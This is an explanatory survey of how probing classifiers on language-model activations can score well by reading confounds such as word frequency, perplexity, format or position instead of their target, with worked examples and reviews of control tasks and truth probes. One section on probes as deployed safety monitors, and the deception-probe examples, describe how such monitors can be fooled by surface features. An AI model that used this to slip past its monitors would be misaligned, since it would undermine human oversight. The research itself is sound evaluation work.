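# Testing whether probes of language models read their target or only word frequency, perplexity and genre

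## What a probe measures and how a confound can imitate it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out what information those numbers hold. *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov's critical review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), where classifiers predicted grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers later applied the method to translation systems and then to large language models, and began to probe for more ambitious properties, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is deceptive.

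A probe can score well without reading its target. Suppose a classifier picks out deceptive answers nine times in ten from a model's internals. It may be detecting deception, but the deceptive answers in the dataset may also have odder wording than the honest ones, or a different layout, and training favours whatever separates the two groups. A confound is a property that accompanies the target in the data and lets a probe score well by reading it instead.

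### From a text to a probe score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long. Anyone training a probe must choose a layer and decide how to handle the text's many tokens. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of a sentence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple linear probe that averages its score over every token of a prompt.

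Call the chosen activation h, and let the label y be 1 when the target property is present and 0 when it is absent. The most common linear probe is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

over n labelled texts. The sum punishes confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. Geometrically, w·h measures how far the activation lies along a single direction, so a linear probe amounts to a proposal that one direction in the model's activation space tracks the property.

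Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simpler recipe, the mass-mean probe, which needs no optimisation. Take the mean activation μ⁺ of the positive examples and the mean μ⁻ of the negative ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(y = 1 | h) = σ(θ·h)

For new data from the same distribution as the training data, "The Geometry of Truth" replaces θ·h with θ·Σ⁻¹h, where θ is the difference between the class means, h is the activation, and Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. The paper avoids logistic regression because it tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce interference from any feature whose direction is not at right angles to it. This happens even when that feature varies independently of truth, so that the data contain no confound. The difference of means avoids this tilt, but a confound still affects it by shifting the means.

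Researchers then score the probe on held-out texts, which played no part in training. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test sets, and they use the validation set to choose the threshold above which the probe raises a flag. Accuracy depends on that threshold. AUROC does not:

AUROC = 1/(n⁺n⁻) · Σ Σ ( 1[s(x) > s(x′)] + ½ · 1[s(x) = s(x′)] )

where s is the probe's score, x runs over the n⁺ positive examples and x′ over the n⁻ negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

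### Four common confounds

Token frequency is how often a token occurs in a corpus, usually as a log count. Loss is the mean negative log probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text, and perplexity is its exponential:

loss = −(1/m) Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens), perplexity = e^loss

for a text of m tokens. For a single token, perplexity is just one over the probability, which is the version that *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) adopts. A token with probability 0.5 has perplexity 2, and one with probability 0.01 has perplexity 100. Low values mean predictable text. Genre is the register or kind of text, such as a news report or a forum post. Format is its layout, such as a multiple-choice template.

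Training a model to predict the next token forces its activations to carry information about frequency and predictability. The model multiplies its final activation by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and the result determines the probability of every possible next token. The final activation therefore determines the expected loss on that token. It also carries token frequency, as Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Direction of Ignorance*. They counted tokens in a large public corpus and fitted a single direction that, when multiplied by the output matrix, approximately reproduces the corpus frequencies. They found such a direction in every model family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia). In Pythia, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, the direction is absent at the start and largely in place within a few thousand steps.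 The final activation has a larger component along this direction when the context is less informative. A linear probe aligned with the direction would therefore partly measure how little the context narrows down the next word.

None of this requires a model to store the loss on tokens it has already processed, but Wang and colleagues found that a linear regression, the simplest kind of probe, can recover much of it from activations. They fitted the regression to predict the average log probability of the text so far, which is the loss with its sign flipped. Across six models, it explained between 51% and 73% of the variance on benchmarks that differed from its training sentences.

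The layer also matters. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) measured how atypical each token's activation looked in the three older models it covers. This measure correlated strongly with log frequency in the lower layers and much less in the upper ones.

The argument is weaker for genre and format. Knowing that a text is a recipe or an exam question helps to predict its next word, so training should leave some trace of it in the model. Surface features do leave traces. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of a small Llama model on statements comparing two numbers, the points clustered by features such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

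### A worked example with 1,000 texts

Suppose a dataset has 500 deceptive texts and 500 honest ones, and perplexity splits them like this:

| | High perplexity | Low perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 450 | 50 |
| Honest | 50 | 450 |

A rule that ignores the activations and labels every high-perplexity text deceptive gets 450 deceptive and 450 honest texts right, which is 90%. It also scores about 90% on a random held-out sample, because the proportions there are roughly the same. Testing on held-out data guards against memorising, but not against a confound that the training and test sets share.

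Next, we draw 50 texts from each of the four cells. The rule gets 100 of these 200 texts right, or 50%, which is chance. A probe that reads deception keeps its earlier score. The test is easy to run, but it discards 800 texts, and with only 200 left, the margin of error on a score is up to about seven percentage points either way.

Real probes can easily fall between these two extremes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, illustrates this with two scores, T and T + aN, where T is 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, N is 1 for a high-perplexity text and 0 otherwise, and a lies between 0 and 1. Both scores rank every deceptive text above every honest one, so both have an AUROC of 1. However, only T + aN changes when perplexity changes and deception does not.

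A mass-mean probe produces exactly this kind of mixture from the 1,000 texts. Suppose each activation is T·u + N·v plus noise, where u and v are directions of length one at right angles to each other. The deceptive texts average u + 0.9v and the honest ones 0.1v. Their difference is u + 0.8v, and so, noise aside, the probe's score is T + 0.8N. The four cells score 1.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0. A threshold of 0.9, halfway between the class means, sorts every text correctly, in the full dataset and in the balanced subset alike. But the 900 texts where perplexity and deception go together sit 0.9 away from the threshold, while the other 100 sit only 0.1 away. Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, and accuracy is about 93% on the full dataset and 77% on the balanced subset. (Klein ran a simulation of this type, with 256-dimensional vectors. Changing only the confound moved the score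 by about 0.75 of the gap between the classes after training on data with 90% agreement, and by about zero after training on balanced data.)

Training on balanced data gives the direction u, but this completely removes the confound's effect on the score only if u and v are at right angles. If they overlap, a change in the confound still moves the score, however the examples are rebalanced. Klein found that, in restaurant reviews, the directions for opinions of the service and opinions of the food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 would mean the same direction.

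### Decoding, reading and using

A high probe score can support three different claims, and discussions of probing often slide from one to another.

One claim is that a classifier can decode the property from the activations. Held-out accuracy is direct evidence for this, but only when compared with a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a flexible enough probe recovers any property computable from the input. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the property is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can recover it, and cites syntactic structure that a nonlinear probe recovered more accurately than linear ones.

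Confounds threaten the stronger claim that this particular probe reads the property and not something correlated with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Klein measured the problem with probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service. The confound was whether the review praised the food, and the two agreed in 90% of the training data, as in the worked example. The best probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of about 0.97. Among the probes statistically tied with the best, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. On reviews where the two opinions disagreed, near-best probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69.

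Klein also tested use of the first person in product reviews, a confound that has almost no natural link with sentiment, the probes' target. The probes became sensitive to it when the two were correlated in the training sample. Balancing the training data removed most of the effect, which indicates that much of it came from the sample. Across Klein's settings, probes with a higher AUROC were sometimes less sensitive to the confound and sometimes more, so choosing the probe with the highest AUROC does not reliably protect against it.

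Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property to produce its output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into thousands of components with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained for that purpose. They then ranked the components by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared components flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Much of what a probe weights most heavily may therefore matter little to the model's behaviour, even if no confound affects the probe.

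### Probes as monitors

Whether a probe reads its target has mattered in practice since developers began building probes into safeguards. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second language model can double the cost of serving it, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes. Their selected probe had a lower error rate than the language-model classifiers in their main comparison, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise describes deployment work that treats probes as a cheap alternative to external classifiers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that probes are cheap to retrain and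 easy to layer on top of a model that keeps changing.

A monitor doesn't need evidence that the model uses the information its probe reads. Barez and colleagues note that a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain the mechanism behind it, though they still list judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing. A monitor does need a score that tracks the target even when the features that usually accompany it change, because correlations in the training set may not hold in real traffic. The perplexity rule in the example catches 90% of the deceptive texts, but it would miss all deception written in fluent, predictable prose and would still flag honest people who write unusually. A similar problem arises in cybersecurity, where requests from attackers closely resemble the far more common requests from defenders, so a probe that had learned only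 the topic would flag both.

### The families of control

Researchers have several ways to check for confounds, and often combine them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, sets its probes beside shuffled labels, a classifier that sees only the words of each scenario, and a random compression of the activations to 64 numbers. The main families are these:

- A text-only baseline is a classifier that sees the words and never the activations.
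- A shuffled-label control trains the same probe on permuted labels, to show what chance looks like.
- A control task gives each word type a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising; selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one.
- Matching means choosing examples so that the classes have the same distribution of the confound.
- A crossed design includes every combination of target and confound, so that neither predicts the other.
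- A negative control applies the probe where the target is absent or does not vary, and where a valid probe should find nothing.
- A confound-only edit rewrites a text so that the confound changes and the target stays put.
- An intervention alters the activations themselves and measures the change in the model's output, which tests whether the model uses the property.

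## Word-class probes tested with random labels and frequency-matched words

Part of speech was an early target for probes, and the scores were high. ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, computes a vector for each word in two successive layers. A linear probe on the first layer's vectors gives 97% of English words the right tag out of 45, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. But most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell from a vector which word it belongs to could simply learn from the training data that "table" is usually a noun and "ate" a verb. It would score well even if the model had never grouped words into nouns and verbs.

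### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can achieve this way. They drew a random tag for each distinct word, or word type, in a standard collection of hand-tagged English sentences. If the tag drawn for "table" was "past-tense verb", every occurrence of "table" got that label, in both the training and test data, regardless of the sentence. They drew each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data, so that guessing common tags works about equally well in both tasks. They then trained the same kind of probe twice, once on the real tags and once on the random ones.

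ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang drew them after its training. To get them right, a probe must identify the word and recall the label it memorised. The ceiling is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. On ELMo's first layer, the two accuracies and their difference, the selectivity, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
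|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe with that much capacity could do nearly as well on any labelling of the vocabulary. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. At a typical setting, the multilayer probe's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

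The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe had enough capacity to detect "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combine them into a tag.

Selectivity compares two tasks that may not be equally hard, so its absolute level is difficult to interpret. In a second experiment, probes had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word type a fixed target, which was the word itself or the first or last word of the sentence. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A rule like pointing to the first word is easy to apply once the probe has recognised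 the word, so the negative selectivity doesn't mean that ELMo contains no syntax.

### Which layer represents parts of speech better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity. They added a baseline that passes ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained network, which mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector.

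| Activations | Linear: real tags | Linear: selectivity | Multilayer: real tags | Multilayer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

The probe on the first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy than the probe on the second, but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to extract there, which may explain the small lead in accuracy. The second layer barely beats the untrained baseline on accuracy, but its linear probe gets only about 65% of the random tags right, against 76% for the baseline. Since this probe has less access to word identity, it must get some of its accuracy from elsewhere, presumably from something that ELMo learned, even though accuracy alone might suggest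 that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

This is still an inference about what a probe does on one task from what it can do on another. A companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, accordingly claims that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

### Shuffled labels are a different test

Many later papers use the term "control task" for something weaker, in which they shuffle the labels across individual examples and retrain the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's design, "table" has the same random label in the training and test sets, so memorising that label can help on the test set. If each occurrence of "table" has its own random label, memorising the training examples doesn't help on new ones, and held-out accuracy falls to chance almost by construction, however large the probe.

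A shuffled-label control is still useful because the best of dozens of layers may score well above 50% by luck on a small test set. The control measures how large this effect is, but it cannot show whether the probe relies on memorised words.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell from the activations of Pythia-6.9B which of two numbers in a prompt was larger. Accuracy was near 100% on the fully trained model and stayed below 56% with shuffled labels, so the probes seemed to pass the random-label test. However, probes on the untrained model already scored 86%. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probes' training pairs, so a probe could learn a rough value for each number token. He, Shen and colleagues conclude that these results do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

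The distinction also explains why control tasks are rare outside research on single words. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. A word type recurs thousands of times, but a sentence usually occurs only once in a dataset, so giving each sentence a fixed random label is the same as shuffling the labels.

A study can follow the random-label procedure closely and still end up with the weaker test. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) examined function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. One question was whether a multilayer probe could find the task's answer, such as the colour of a named object, in the activations. For the control, Nadaf gave each object a random colour that stayed the same across eight phrasings of the question. But the test objects were all new to the probe, so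 memorising the training objects could not help. The control therefore mainly measured how well a probe can do by knowing which answers are common.

The control changed the result for colour. The probe counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses, and there were only about eight colours, so a high score was easy to get. The probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models, far above Nadaf's threshold of 0.10, but the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Selectivity, the probe's score minus the control's, was therefore negative on every model, and the probe failed on all six. Probes for other tasks passed easily. On naming an object's category, for instance, the probe for one Gemma model scored 0.93 and its control 0.20.

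Nadaf also treats the colour result as evidence that no decoder tried could recover the colour from the activations. The test was not sensitive enough to show that. Selectivity, the probe's score minus the control's, had to reach 0.05 to count, and on three of the six models the control scored above 0.95, so even a perfect probe would have failed. The test set held only 17 of the 85 objects, so a gap of 0.06 amounts to a single object. Nadaf was right to discard the six successes because of the control, but the result doesn't show whether the activations contain the colour.

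### The information-theoretic objection

A more basic objection is that there is nothing wrong with a probe that learns the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

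H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new data is at least H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. "The activations encode it" versus "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn to predict the label from information in the activations.

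Memorised words fit this account. If a probe tags "table" correctly because it recognises the word, then the activation did contain information about the part of speech, by way of the word's identity. To find out how much the model adds to that, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function c, which strips the activation down to something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. The gain is the difference in information:

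gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated it for BERT, an early transformer model, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five of them. In their other task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part of speech is not very informative to probe for, since the word alone nearly determines it.

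The argument undermines more than control tasks. As long as a model gives every word in every sentence a different vector, its activations hold exactly as much information about the labels as the original text. Pimentel and colleagues prove this themselves. By this measure, an untrained network would usually do as well as a trained one, and they conclude that the field needs a definition of how easily information can be extracted. Selectivity is a crude attempt at one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. That total reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

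Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting a probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL term measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions from the same activations. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned its task well, and the loss alone does not show which. They then showed that selectivity and the gain have errors of the same form when measured in loss, and concluded that the two criteria are equivalent.

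The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. For Hewitt and Liang's labels this is false: they depend on the word, the activations reveal the word, and a linear probe gets 71% of them right. The assumption fits shuffled labels much better. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with the idea that only the probe can solve a control task. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model, so it depends on the activations as well. (Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers relies on this dependence.)

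The experimental support for equivalence is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings per language, Zhu and Rudzicz found rank correlations between selectivity and gain of 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French (1 would mean identical rankings). They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion correlate about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. But that mostly suggests that none of these rankings is reliable. Belinkov accepts the near-equivalence in his review, which seems too generous.

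*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a probe can extract from the activations beyond what it can extract from a baseline, such as the word's context-free vector. With the baseline accounted for, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. This fits the suspicion that ELMo's first layer had the highest accuracy because of word identity.

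### What selectivity misses

Control tasks detect memorising, and a probe can fail to read its target without memorising anything. Suppose a vocabulary has 500 verbs and 500 nouns, and that 450 of the verbs are frequent and 450 of the nouns are rare. Compare three probes, counting each word once:

| What the probe picks up | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class only | 100% | 50% | 50 |
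| Word frequency only | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Word class, and can also memorise words | 100% | 95% | 5 |

The second probe labels every frequent word a verb and is right 90% of the time without using word class. On the control task it scores about 50%, because each random label is given to half of the frequent words and half of the rare ones. Its selectivity is 40 points, close to that of the ideal probe and far above that of the third probe, which does detect word class. The random labels are unrelated to both word class and frequency, so the difference in accuracy cannot show which of the two the probe was using. The same would be true of any other confound, such as how well known the subject of a question is.

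Conditioning on the word would expose a probe that reads only word frequency, because a word's frequency is fixed and adds nothing once the word is known. This works for part of speech because a word's part of speech can depend on context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. It cannot work when the target is a fixed property of the word, such as being the name of an animal, because the word then determines the target. The alternative is to compare words that have the same frequency.

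### Matching words on frequency

He and colleagues did this in the Pythia study in October 2026. They wanted to know when a model's output matrix begins to group words by meaning, so their probes read the matrix's rows, one for each vocabulary token, and not activations. They labeled words with 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. For each category, a linear probe had to separate the rows of that category's words from all other rows.

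In Pythia-160M, the median score across categories rose from 0.50 before training to 0.87 at the end, with most of the rise between steps 128 and 1,000. The score is the average of the accuracy on words inside the category and the accuracy on words outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Word frequency could also explain the rise. Each training step moves the row of the correct next token towards the current activation and the other rows away from it, so a frequent token's row should develop differently from a rare one's. The frequency direction that Liu and colleagues found in Pythia also forms early in training.

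Each category label covers only whole words of at least three letters, but the rows outside the category include word fragments, punctuation and other scripts. A probe could therefore beat chance on any category just by recognising whole words.

He and colleagues used three controls:

- They trained a probe on metadata alone: the token's log frequency, its length, the size of its row, whether it begins with a space, and what kind of characters it contains. This is a text-only baseline for single words.
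- They replaced each category with a random set of tokens from the same bins of frequency, length, row size and the other metadata.
- They shuffled the category labels within those bins.

In the last two controls, unlike in an ordinary shuffled-label control, a fake category consists mostly of frequent short words if the real one does. A probe that relies on frequency will do just as well on the fake category, so its score there shows how well a probe can do from frequency alone. An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between label and frequency, so even a probe that reads only frequency scores better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

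The metadata probe did well on some categories early in training, but from step 512 on, the real probes had a higher median score. At step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both kinds of fake category, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. At the end of training, the median score was 0.27 above the corresponding threshold, so the threshold was about 0.60. Frequency, the other metadata and random variation can explain the first 0.10 above chance, but not the remaining 0.27.

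He and colleagues also found that the probes had memorised some words. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space, and 37% of the category words in the test set had such a variant in the training set. When the team kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell from 0.87 to 0.84. One category, nouns for relations, fell to exactly chance at every checkpoint. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words, and the original probe had apparently just recognised them in another spelling. The other 34 categories survived the new split, but the team did not rerun the frequency-matched controls on it. It also ran none of these controls on the larger Pythia-1B, where the categories emerged at about the same time.

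The matching controls only for the properties used to define the bins. The word frequencies come from a separate evaluation text rather than Pythia's training data, and the match was looser where a bin was empty. A random matched set also mixes nouns with verbs, so a probe for animal names that had only learned to recognise nouns would score higher than a probe for the random set. The results therefore show that the rows contain more than metadata, but not that they distinguish every category by meaning.

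### Why 20 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21

For each category, checkpoint and type of fake category, He and colleagues drew 20 fakes. A permutation test turns such scores into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of fake scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of fakes)

The 1 on top is there because the real score counts as one of the possible arrangements. If the real category is no different from the fakes, all 21 scores are interchangeable, and the real one has a 1 in 21 chance of coming out highest. So even if it beats every fake by a wide margin, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and only more shuffles could make it smaller. (For another test in the same study the team drew 200, which allows p-values down to 1/201, or about 0.005.)

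Twenty shuffles per category are too few to establish a result for any one of the 35 categories. The 95th percentile of 20 scores lies between the highest and the second highest, so a category with no real structure could exceed it up to 2 times in 21. About three of the 35 might therefore pass each control by luck. A standard correction for 35 tests would require a p-value of 0.05/35, or 1/700, which needs at least 699 shuffles per category. The amount of computation is a likely reason for stopping at 20, since that already meant 44,800 extra probes over 32 checkpoints. The overall result is much more secure than the individual ones, because 33 or 35 categories are very unlikely to pass by luck when only about three would be expected to.

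### The same controls applied to position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) combines a control task with a matched shuffle. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two models reason in writing before answering, then copied single activations from this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run then gave the right answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label. Over 25 tasks, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

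The confound here is position, because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. One control assigned a fixed random label to each position, using position in place of word type. Because positions recur in every question, labels memorised in training also help on the test set. These control probes averaged 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, which shows that probes can partly identify an activation's position in the text.

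The other control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, much as the Pythia study shuffled labels within frequency bins. This preserves the success rate at each position, so the control's score shows how well a probe can do from position alone. The control scored only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. All 50 probes beat it, although the weakest, for Qwen on questions about causes, had an AUROC of only 0.52. The real probes also worked to some extent on tasks they were not trained on, where the position controls were close to chance.

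Position therefore explains little of the result, but neither control accounts for how easy the question is. Llama produced no recovering activations for 350 of the 9,120 questions, so some questions have far fewer than others. A probe that only detected whether a question was easy would beat chance at every position. It would also have positive selectivity against both controls, because both break the link between the labels and the question.

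## Truth probes tested against probable and improbable text

True sentences tend to be more predictable than false ones. People write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Japan, so a language model learns to assign the true version a higher probability. Wang and colleagues showed that much of a text's loss can be recovered from activations. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could therefore score well just by measuring how predictable each statement is.

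Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early truth probe, a neural network with three hidden layers. They compiled about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and animals, and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other five. Its average accuracy at the language model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B.

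Azaria and Mitchell also tested whether the model's own probability for a sentence would work as well as the probe, and found that it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gives the false sentence "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 1 in 2 million and the true sentence "The world is round and rotates" about 1 in 34 billion, while the probe gave them truth scores of 0.03 and 0.62. (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), attribute the link with length and word frequency to the probes, but Azaria and Mitchell reported it for sentence probability.) A fairer baseline compares how probable a sentence is after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", which cancels out length and word frequency, but it was right only 56% of the time.

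The probe is clearly better than sentence probability at telling true sentences from false ones, but it may still rely partly on predictability. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual claims by always choosing the most probable next token. About half were true, but the probe labelled roughly 70% of them true. Azaria and Mitchell thought this might mean that the probe labels any plausible sentence true. It still tended to score the true sentences higher than the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 at one layer.

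### Why "not" reverses the confound

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on negated facts. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts reached only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

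About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that had learned nothing relevant would score around 50%. A score of 37% means the probe was tracking something that tends to reverse when "not" is added, and predictability is a good candidate.

Marks and Tegmark measured this in "The Geometry of Truth", which they released in 2023 and revised in 2024. They wrote statements from fixed templates and correlated their truth with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave them:

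| Template | Correlation of truth with log probability | Estimated accuracy of the rule "probable means true" |
|---|---|---|
| The city of X is in Y | .85 | 95% |
| The city of X is not in Y | −.63 | 21% |
| The Spanish word X means Y | .95 | over 99% |
| The Spanish word X does not mean Y | −.89 | 3% |

The last column converts the correlations into the accuracy of a rule that labels the more probable half of each dataset true. The conversion assumes that log probabilities are normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false statements. On plain translations, probability alone would label statements as accurately as any truth probe.

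The sign reverses because "not" changes which statements are true much more than it changes which words the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, partly because the sentence is about Paris, which is associated with France. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes part of the mechanism. The attention heads that support the original answer attend to it less under negation, but the reduction can be too small to stop the model from favouring that answer. A simpler reason is that almost any other country would make the negated sentence true, so the remaining probability is split among many true completions.

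Training a probe on statements together with their negations therefore removes most of what it could gain by tracking probability instead of truth. If the two sets are equally large and log probabilities are standardised within each, the correlation between truth and log probability in the combined data is the average of the correlations in the two sets, which is .11 for cities and .03 for translations.

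Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean probes on single datasets and on such pairs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later set their results beside a text-only baseline, which learned from the words and letter sequences of the same training statements:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
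| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |

The wording of number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", is a confound. A high first number usually makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false, so the text-only classifier scores 99% on "larger than" statements and then gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe does almost the same. City statements don't have this problem, because Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. A probe therefore can't improve its score by associating "China" with true statements, and the text-only classifier scores 46%.

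The third row is the best evidence against the probability explanation. The rule "probable means true" would get about 3% of the negated translations right, while the probes get 96% and 99%. The fourth row is much weaker evidence, though its results look as strong, because truth and probability correlate at .95 on plain translations. The text-only baseline can't rule out the probability explanation there, since a classifier trained on only a few thousand statements about numbers has no information linking a Spanish word to its translation. The baseline rules out a confound in the wording, but not one that depends on what the language model has learned.

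Even the third row does not rule out some dependence on probability. A score that gives probability less weight than truth, like the mixed score in the earlier worked example, would still rank the negated translations correctly, but by a smaller margin.

### Text that is probable or improbable but not true or false

Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset, called "likely", in which the probability of the text varies without regard to truth. They had Llama-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens on no set subject and made the last token either the most probable continuation or the 100th most probable. One of the improbable passages is a programmer's question that breaks off at "I have installed python 3.7 together". They trained probes on this dataset to distinguish the two kinds of ending.

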